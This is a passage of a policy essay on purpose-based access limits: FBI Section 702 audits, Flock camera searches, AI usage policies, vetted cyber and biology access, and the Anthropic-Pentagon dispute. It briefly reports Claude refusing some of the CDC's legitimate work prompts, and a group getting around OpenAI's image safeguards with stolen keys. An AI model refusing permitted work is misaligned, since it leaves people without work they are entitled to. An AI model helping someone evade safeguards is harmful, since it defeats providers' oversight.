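| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.7% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No figure |

Batch searches in a single investigation of foreign hackers account for most of the increase in 2021, which makes that year's total misleading. But the number of searches in 2022 was still 86% lower than in 2020.

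The FBI's own auditors found a similar improvement in samples that also included data from other foreign intelligence surveillance. The share of searches that met the standard rose from 82% of 2,159 searches in the year ending in March 2021 to 96% of 558 searches between July 2021 and March 2022.

The inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each reform because so many came close together, but their timing gives some evidence. Searches fell sharply late in 2021, and the new opt-in setting was the only apparent explanation the court could find. The case for having lawyers approve every batch of searches is also strong. Batches produced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021, but reviewers have found only two searches that broke the standard since that approval began. Part of the reason is that staff now run far fewer batches, down from 51 in the spring of 2022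 to five in the spring of 2025.

The effect of typed reasons is harder to isolate, because the FBI introduced them within months of the other changes and expanded its training soon afterwards. The inspector general thinks, plausibly, that having to type a reason made staff consider the standard before searching. The typed reasons certainly helped reviewers, who could now compare a stated reason with the facts of a case.

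### Inside the 98.6%

In the first year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as concerning Americans. They found violations in 127, a compliance rate of 98.6%. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, gives a later rate of 98.9%.

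Of the 127 violations, 68 broke the three-part standard, and most of the others lacked a lawyer's approval. Typing errors caused 37 of the 68, since good grounds to search for one person don't justify a search for somebody with a similar name. In another 13 cases, the user forgot to narrow the search as planned. In the remaining 18, about one in 500 searches, the user did not have enough facts.

Three other searches met the standard even though the user had not written down enough of the facts. Nextgov/FCW reports that only 28% of searches in 2025 returned any Section 702 information, down from 38% in 2024, even though each was supposed to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. An investigator may have good grounds to look for something that isn't there, so the other 72% weren't necessarily improper, but the low rate suggests that "reasonably likely" is a generous test in practice.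 A reviewer could use these results to check how well each office predicts what it will find.

The inspector general did not assess individual searches and relied on the lawyers' findings. The lawyers work from logs that the FBI sends them every week, because they have no direct access to its systems.

### Searches missing from the log

In August 2024 the lawyers learned about a filter that let FBI employees list everyone who had been in contact with a surveillance target, pick one of them, and read that person's messages. The lawyers decided that each use of the filter was a new search. The system had not required a reason for these searches or checked for approval. It had not recorded them either, so nobody can now find out how many of them were about Americans.

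The lawyers thought most of the filtered searches would have met the standard, because the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search. But picking one American out of a foreigner's contacts is just what the rules were meant to control, and the facts that justify reading the foreigner's messages may have nothing to do with the American. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a critical briefing from a law and policy institute, argues that the reported number of searches for 2024 is therefore incomplete and that the compliance rate can't be taken at face value. The briefing is right that the number is incomplete, but the rate may still be accurate for the searches that the FBI logged.

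The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and brought it back later that year with logging and the usual prompts. According to ODNI, the court approved the government's procedures in March 2025. A year later, the court found that the FBI had been using a similar filter and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too, according to the Brennan Center, which relied on press reports about an opinion that was still classified. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools to comply with the search rules.

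FBI staff must also mark whether each search is about an American. Most of the checks don't apply to searches marked as foreign, so a mislabeled search about an American can avoid them. The lawyers reviewed more than 11,000 searches marked as foreign and found 66 that were about Americans. One employee who had relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. In an earlier case, an employee chose the wrong label so they could read the results without typing a reason.

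### Penalties and reluctance

In June 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for staff who break the search rules. By November 2024 it had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. All six employees lost their access until they completed more training, and none has had a second finding. The FBI referred one other employee for a misconduct investigation, over searches about members of the media. ODNI's fact sheet says that staff involved in any violation lose access immediately, but the inspector general found that the FBI sometimes waives this suspension for mistakes such as typing errors.

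These penalties are mild, but they seem to worry people. Several witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues talked about "FISA jail", and some suggested that staff now avoid searches they ought to make. None of the staff interviewed admitted being reluctant themselves. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has raised the same concern. In its own report, the board credits the approval requirement with reducing violations.

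No one has studied why the number of searches fell so much, and it rose by about a third in 2025. Auditors can use the log to identify improper searches, but it doesn't record useful searches that someone decided not to make. The FBI also keeps no record of requests that its deputy director turns down, so auditors can't tell whether he refuses too many or too few.

### The law in 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and that the court can still oversee them. These orders allow collection until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

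The leading Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. A judge would then assess the facts before the search, instead of an FBI lawyer as happens now. The inspector general wants the Justice Department to continue its own reviews, though Congress's order to audit every search was due to end by April 2026.

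### Licence-plate cameras

American police also have to give a reason when they search the camera network run by Flock Safety, a company whose cameras photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. A police force can search its own cameras and those of other forces that share their data.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on a Danville, Illinois, police log of camera searches by forces across the country. The site counted more than 4,000 searches that officers had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Some officers had entered only "ICE", the initials of the federal immigration agency, as the reason, although Illinois restricts the use of its camera data for immigration enforcement. The same month, an officer in Texas searched cameras around the country for a woman and gave the reason that she had had an abortion.

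These officers were open about what they were doing, but nobody had to approve their reasons before a search ran. At the FBI, lawyers from outside the bureau read the reasons, a court could reject the rules, and staff could lose their access. In Danville, the entries drew attention because journalists obtained the log.

The Illinois secretary of state then investigated Flock's data sharing and announced in August 2025 that the company had given federal border officers access to Illinois cameras. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies and began to reject searches of Illinois cameras if the stated reason contained words such as "immigration" or "abortion". The filter stops a careless officer, but a determined one can type "investigation" instead, which will leave the next auditor with less evidence. The FBI got better evidence by asking for more detailed reasons and having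 a lawyer read them.

### How common is misuse?

Neither the FBI's figures nor the Flock logs show how often people search for personal reasons. Minnesota's legislative auditor tried to measure this in the state's driver's licence records. It reported in 2013 that, over a year, more than half of about 11,000 law enforcement users had made searches that looked questionable.

That figure is alarming, but it is an upper estimate of how many people misused the records, because a questionable search may have an innocent explanation. For example, an officer might look up the same driver ten times because he keeps stopping her for speeding. The figure also counts users rather than searches, so it doesn't show how many questionable searches each user made. To identify the innocent searches, an auditor would need to know the reason for each search, preferably from a note made at the time.

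### Can a false reason still be useful?

An obvious objection to all these systems is that users can lie about their reasons. In 2023, a police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, entered false reasons when he used Flock cameras to follow his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend, searching for their cars 228 times. The requirement to give a reason did not protect either of them at the time. But the log kept his searches and the reasons he gave, and he later lost his police certification.

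Without a written reason, a user who comes under suspicion can make one up when questioned or claim to have forgotten. Honest users can forget too, and the inspector general notes that FBI staff may not remember why they made a search weeks or months earlier unless they wrote the reason down. At least one FBI field office now asks for a reason and a lawyer's approval for every search, including those about foreigners. Its agents told the inspector general that they liked having the record because it protects them if somebody later questions a search.

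A false reason is easier to detect when it has to be specific. "Investigation" is almost impossible to disprove. If the chief had needed to enter a case number and explain how the car related to the case, he would have had to invent a case, which an auditor could look up, or cite a real one, whose file would not mention his former girlfriend. Someone who makes only one search and has a suitable case to cite could still avoid detection.

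## How do AI companies restrict purposes today, and do the limits hold?

Most people who use an AI model never have to say what they will use it for. They accept a usage policy when they open an account, and the provider watches for violations. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic expanded a stricter arrangement for cybersecurity and biology, in which customers describe their work before they get fuller access. For a few weeks that summer, the US government also restricted who could use the newest models.

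### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including people who reach Claude through another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Most of the policy is a list of prohibited uses, covering weapons, fraud, surveillance, elections and many other areas.

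Several of the prohibitions depend on purpose. A customer may not identify an anonymous person "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", but the same section allows for journalism. If the voice model came with this policy, the stalker who used it to identify a podcast speaker would clearly break the policy, but a reporter who used it to identify the speaker on a leaked recording probably would not. Neither would have to tell Anthropic why they wanted the name.

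The policy allows other uses on conditions. In eleven areas, including diagnosis, credit, insurance, housing and employment, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. These areas overlap heavily with the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act. A hospital could easily meet the policy's conditions. The insurer might too, if an underwriter reviewed each depression score and the applicants had agreed to share health data. It would still have to get around a ban on inferring emotions for anything except medical or safety reasons, perhaps by arguing that depression is an illness and not an emotion.

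Anthropic can't see from its own servers whether the underwriter studied the score or clicked "approve" without reading it. Providers also have no technical measures to enforce some of their terms. In 2024, the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the legal scholar Mark Lemley reported in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the providers' terms prohibited professional advice.

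When Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit the account, or close it. It doesn't need a court's permission for any of these.

### Licences for downloadable models

A developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off a user by closing an account, so it has to rely on the licence. The best-known family of such licences, Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. The FCRA places a somewhat similar requirement on people who resell credit reports. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a licence that forbids using it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models, with a separate list of prohibited uses. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models might make decisions in areas like healthcare and housing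 less fair, Meta cited that list as one of its precautions.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would enforce most of these terms. Suppose a man downloads an image generator under a RAIL licence and uses it to make a sexual picture of a colleague. A developer who wanted to sue him for breaking the licence would face several problems.

A copyright licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. A model's weights are numbers set by a training process, and Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect them. It probably doesn't protect the pictures a model generates either, and most providers don't claim to own what their models produce. If nobody owns the weights, the man could already copy them without permission, so the licence gave him nothing new.

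The developer could argue that the licence is also a contract and that the licensee broke it. But contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Courts in some parts of the country will enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law lets anyone copy, while others won't, so the result may depend on where the developer sues.

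The man must also have made the promise himself. If a friend gave him the file, he may have no contract with the developer. Similarly, a user who posts a model's output online can't bind the strangers who collect it. Henderson and Lemley consider the remaining legal options, including laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks, and expect little help from them. That seems right for this man, because he ran a published file on his own computer.

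Their argument is strongest against terms that protect a company from competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models, and a court might strike down such a term under competition law even if the contract is otherwise valid. Meta's Llama 2 licence banned using the model's output to improve other language models, but the Llama 3.1 licence allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". A court would probably be more willing to enforce a promise not to harass a colleague, provided the man had agreed to it, because that promise has much less to do with copying.

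When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no model maker had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use. Makers had good opportunities to sue, since many people were using Stable Diffusion to make intimate images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney had sued the owners of websites that misused open models this way, but under a state law rather than the licence.

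Microsoft came close to a test case the same month when it sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's image models, which Microsoft hosts. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group used. But Microsoft relied mainly on statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a paying customer who uses their own account for a forbidden purpose. When Anthropic accused Alibaba and other companies in 2026 of copying Claude, which its terms plainly forbid, it described account bans and product changes as its remedies.

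### The case for unenforceable terms

When customers accept a usage policy, they agree in advance to the grounds on which the provider can close their accounts. The policy serves this purpose even if no court ever awards damages under it. It also affects how honest companies behave. A hospital's lawyer who reads that a qualified person must review every diagnosis will probably insist on a reviewer, whether or not Anthropic would ever find out. Suspension mostly works against people who have something to lose by evading it, since a banned customer can open another account or buy access from a reseller.

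Henderson and Lemley accept that weak terms leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful misuse, but they would still prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid. One reason is that a company can write terms that deter honest researchers or rivals without anyone's approval.

California's AI Transparency Act combines the two methods. It requires large developers to put a hidden label in the content their systems generate, and to require licensees by contract to keep the label working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the weights have no copyright, revoking the licence might not legally prevent further use, but the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the system. A legislature could support restrictions on purpose in the same way, by making it illegal to keep using a model after the developer has revoked a licence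 for misuse.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their filters for customers they have vetted.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave about 50 selected organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could test their own defences. In June 2026 it added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

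OpenAI's programme was open to applications. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added higher tiers for people who could show that they defend computer systems. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes it harder for a thief or reseller to use an approved person's account.

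According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, as of June 2026 the company chose among applicants by considering who they were, what they planned to do, the risk, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general. The last criterion probably favours a large software company over a small charity with an equally good purpose. Most approved customers got GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for jobs such as analysing malware. A smaller group could apply to use a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to break into systems with the owner's permission.

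The contract that organisations accept does much of what a purpose certification does. The customer guarantees that its application is true and promises to tell OpenAI if anything important in it changes. It may use the access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only for its own staff. It must immediately report any suspected use for other purposes. OpenAI can end the access without a refund. If a violation leads other people to bring claims against OpenAI, the customer must cover them, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

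Most of Henderson and Lemley's objections are much weaker against a contract like this, because OpenAI knows who signed it and the main promise concerns attacks on other people's computers, not copying.

Anthropic's equivalent had one level of access until October 2026, when the company divided access into three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements for each.

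| Tier | Work it unlocks | Evidence from the applicant | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Identity or business check, description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Also a record of such work or other professional credentials | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and a review that involves the US government | Up to 25 |

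The second tier requires the kind of proof that ChoicePoint's false customers would have struggled to produce. A small testing firm with no accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

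Anthropic is stricter about a security firm's clients than the FCRA is about a reseller's customers. The firm needs separate approval for each service it sells, and its own staff usually operate Claude and give the client only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves with the safeguards relaxed. As a result, it rarely has to rely on a reseller's claims about what an unknown customer intends to do.

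Customers in the programme generally have to let Anthropic store their queries so that its staff can review those its software flags. Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells Claude, doesn't yet support this human review, and for now only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data storage can take part. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

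Approval doesn't unlock every use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier description of the programme, separates uses that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from those that also have a defensive purpose. Verified customers could apply to unlock only the second kind. The current rules forbid extortion and physical damage in every tier, along with "any request with stated malicious intent". That last ban applies only to users who reveal their malicious intent.

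In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme to the checks that banks run on their customers. A bank learns what is normal for each customer to spot unusual transactions, and it looks more closely at customers in risky lines of work. The comparison fits well, and like a bank, Anthropic can sometimes see where the activity is directed. If a tester has Claude probe a network, the log will often contain the network's address, but it may not if she only asks for an attack program and runs it elsewhere.

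### Vetted access for biology

In May 2025, Anthropic described how it had granted early exemptions from its biological and chemical weapons filters. It vetted customers by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. From these checks, Anthropic could learn who the customers were and how careful they were, but little about what they wanted to know.

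OpenAI's newer terms give purpose a much larger role. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to have a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. An approved applicant may use the access "solely" for the activities described in its application. Examples in the terms include vaccine development, public-health work, supervised teaching and regulatory compliance.

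Suppose a university laboratory gets approval to develop a malaria test and later wants help with a vaccine. Its approved application doesn't cover the vaccine, even though vaccine development is among OpenAI's examples, so the laboratory would have to tell OpenAI about the change. Under a prohibited-use list, it could start the vaccine work without telling OpenAI.

The terms also address employees who misuse legitimate access, like the nurse who looks up a stranger's records. They ask the customer to confirm that it has ways for staff to report misconduct, checks on who has access, and a named person responsible for oversight. The customer must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These duties give the customer part of the supervision, since a laboratory director is much more likely than OpenAI to know whether anyone in the building works on anthrax.

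These terms cover OpenAI's mainstream models. Institutions apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology. OpenAI also allows some approved institutions to get more detailed answers on subjects that could serve either medicine or weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues for this selective access on the grounds that people who prevent and respond to biological threats should have tools at least as powerful as the threats require. The argument depends on the vetting, because the same detail would be just as useful to an attacker who passed it.

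Anthropic has moved more slowly with its strongest models. When Fable 5's filters flag a biology query, a weaker model answers it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, and that this mainly helped people who ask about symptoms or laboratory results, or who are studying biology. Better filters can therefore reduce the number of honest people who have to explain their purpose. Professional researchers still had to wait. Later that month, Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme to give them access to its Mythos models, and had begun enrolling participants. By November, its usage policy mentioned a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the one for cybersecurity.

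### The government steps in

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The same month, his administration ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, days after releasing them. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the administration's request, only a small group of government-approved customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The group had about 20 customers, which OpenAI did not name.

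Officials were worried about cyberattacks, with some reason. Anthropic itself had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. But the order to Anthropic was a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. Its terms shut out a French hospital that wanted to fix its own software, but would have let in an American criminal. In practice, the order shut out all of Anthropic's customers.

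Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. It accepted the restriction as a temporary step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

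The restriction on Anthropic was short. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* links the return of Fable 5 to the lifting of US export controls. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported on 3 July that Anthropic had restored both models.

Approved lists remain, however. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies use the most advanced models before their public release. Membership was in great demand, but the programme confused people outside the administration. A company that doesn't know a list's criteria can't prepare a good application, and an auditor who doesn't know them can't tell whether officials applied them fairly. By contrast, Congress published the list of permitted purposes for credit reports.

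By December, verified customers in all three tiers of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme could use Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic reviewed every application for the highest tier together with the US government. This is better than an unexplained list because applicants know roughly what they have to prove.

OpenAI has a separate tier for government work, and its terms limit purpose more tightly than those of its ordinary cybersecurity programme. A defence contractor may use it only to support an approved government mission. If the contractor's staff use the same model to protect the company's own payroll system, they break the terms, although the work is defensive, lawful and probably harmless. (Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the reverse problem, a supplier that wants to limit what the government does.)

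### What each restriction tests

These restrictions differ in how much attention they pay to the user, the purpose and the model's capability.

| Restriction | User | Purpose | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Little checking of most users | Matters for some bans, but users don't have to state it | Not a factor |
| Project Glasswing | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Testing their own defences | Covers one unusually capable model |
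| OpenAI's cybersecurity programme | Identity and business checks | Defensive, authorised work | More approval for more specialised models |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | Identity checks, and professional evidence for higher tiers | Description of the work, separate approval for client services | More approval for more dangerous tasks |
| OpenAI's biology terms | Institution and authority to apply | Only activities in the approved application | Separate application for the most capable model |
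| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nationality | Not a factor | Prompted by fears of cyberattacks |
| Customer list for GPT-5.6 Sol | Government approval | No published test | Prompted by fears of cyberattacks |

AI companies check who a user is much more thoroughly than what the user plans to do. They can compare a passport with a face and a company's name with a public register, but they can do little more than judge whether a description of planned work sounds plausible. The evidence Anthropic wants from testing firms helps, even though it covers only their past, because a firm that has done authorised work for years is more likely to want the model for that.

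OpenAI's biology terms come closest to a permissible-purpose rule. Each customer has a closed list of activities, has vouched that the list is accurate, and can lose access for going beyond it. But OpenAI decides what goes on the list, can change the terms by posting a new version, and doesn't have to let anyone outside the company inspect its decisions. The terms also cover only customers who want more than the standard service. Everyone else can use OpenAI's ordinary models for any purpose that its usage policies don't forbid.

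It is hard to tell how well the limits on approved customers hold. Neither company's description of its programme gives the number of customers removed or the reasons for removing them. As with FCRA enforcement, a low number would not prove that misuse was rare.

Permitted purpose is easier to check in cybersecurity than in most other fields, because a break-in test is legitimate only if the system's owner has agreed to it, and the owner can confirm that. Anthropic requires companies' and governments' own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but its published requirements don't include submitting those approvals. A tester with a real job and real certificates could therefore attack a former client's network, and her queries might look the same as those from her earlier paid work. If the log shows which network she attacked, though, an investigator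 can ask its owner whether she had permission.

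## Can a supplier hold a government to permitted purposes?

Until 2026, the US Department of Defense used Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute over those two limits is the leading test of whether an AI company can restrict what a government does with its model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers had. It could use them to analyse foreign intelligence, attack computer systems and collect some kinds of intelligence. The terms were therefore a list of prohibited uses, and by the end Anthropic was defending only two of the prohibitions.

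Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to the terms, but Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model after deployment. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software that produces them can't block anything.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

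In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential.

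Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under one law in California and under the other in Washington, because Congress had assigned cases under the second law to the appeals court there.

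### The case for each side

The Pentagon mainly argues that the elected president and Congress should decide how the military may use AI, rather than Anthropic's unelected chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes the work and then reserves control over lawful military uses.

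Exceptions also pose a practical problem. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. If so, a commander under attack might have to wait for the company's permission. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

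Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It thought Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Suppose an agency may lawfully buy phone-location records, read public social media posts and search licence-plate photographs. Combining these into a profile of one person takes an analyst an hour. Profiling all 500,000 residents of a city would take 250 analysts a full year, so no agency would do it, and legislators had little reason to forbid it. A model might do the same work in days. Each step would still be lawful, but the result would be mass surveillance.

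The argument about weapons should weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon can test a model's reliability itself. The argument about surveillance gets stronger as models improve, but it gives a company less justification for deciding the matter alone, because how far a state may watch its citizens is more a political question than a technical one.

A government may reasonably insist on a supplier that sets no conditions, and a company may reasonably refuse to be that supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model. The dispute went to court because Hegseth decided to punish the refusal instead of buying elsewhere.

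### Two courts and two definitions

The two courts reached opposite results, partly because they were applying different laws.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
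| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was the designation a punishment for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 concerns "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a hearing. Michael's memorandum had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Yet the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, which would be unusual if he suspected the company of sabotage.

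The government also changed its account of the danger. It first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that many other technology suppliers could do the same.

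The Washington judges gave the government more deference. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits the definition even if it has good reasons.

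Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote kill switch, but pointed out that training shapes every new version of Claude and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

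The majority was right that training can restrict a customer more effectively than a contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The safeguards had prevented the agency from doing some of its work, though nobody suggested malice.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something underhand, because it ends a list that begins with "sabotage", and that Congress had meant to stop "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

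Henderson's reading is more convincing than the majority's. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's definition the Pentagon could treat almost any of these companies as a security risk and choose which to exclude. The wording does give the majority some support, since only one verb in the list comes with the word "maliciously".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court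 to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory in court would not let Anthropic hold the Pentagon to the company's two limits. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for refusing, but leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully and buy from another supplier.

### What other suppliers accepted

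Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. His January memorandum applied to all of them. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memorandum as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it was lies. He was writing about a rival that had just won the business, so his memo is poor evidence of what the safeguards can do. A technical safeguard controlled by the supplier could restrict the Pentagon in a way that Anthropic's contract did not, but it would still have to infer the purpose from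 the request.

Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity.

An "any lawful use" clause adds nothing to existing law, though it resembles a permissible-purpose rule with a single entry. It also leaves the Pentagon's own lawyers to decide, at least at first, what is lawful. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms for government work are narrower, but the government approves the missions they allow, so the terms can't stop the government from choosing a bad mission.

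### Government exceptions in credit reporting

The FCRA does not rely on credit bureaus to police the government's use of credit reports either. Several of its provisions remove or weaken the usual checks when the government is the customer.

| Section | What the government can get | Check on its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1681e(e)(3) | A resold report for a security-clearance decision, without the bureau learning which agency wanted it | The agency certifies to the reseller that secrecy is necessary |
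| 1681f | A person's name, addresses and employers, past and present | None stated |
| 1681u | For FBI counterintelligence and terrorism investigations, identifying details and the names of a person's banks | A senior FBI official certifies the request; a full report needs a court order |
| 1681v | For agencies that investigate international terrorism, a person's entire file | The agency certifies that it needs the information |

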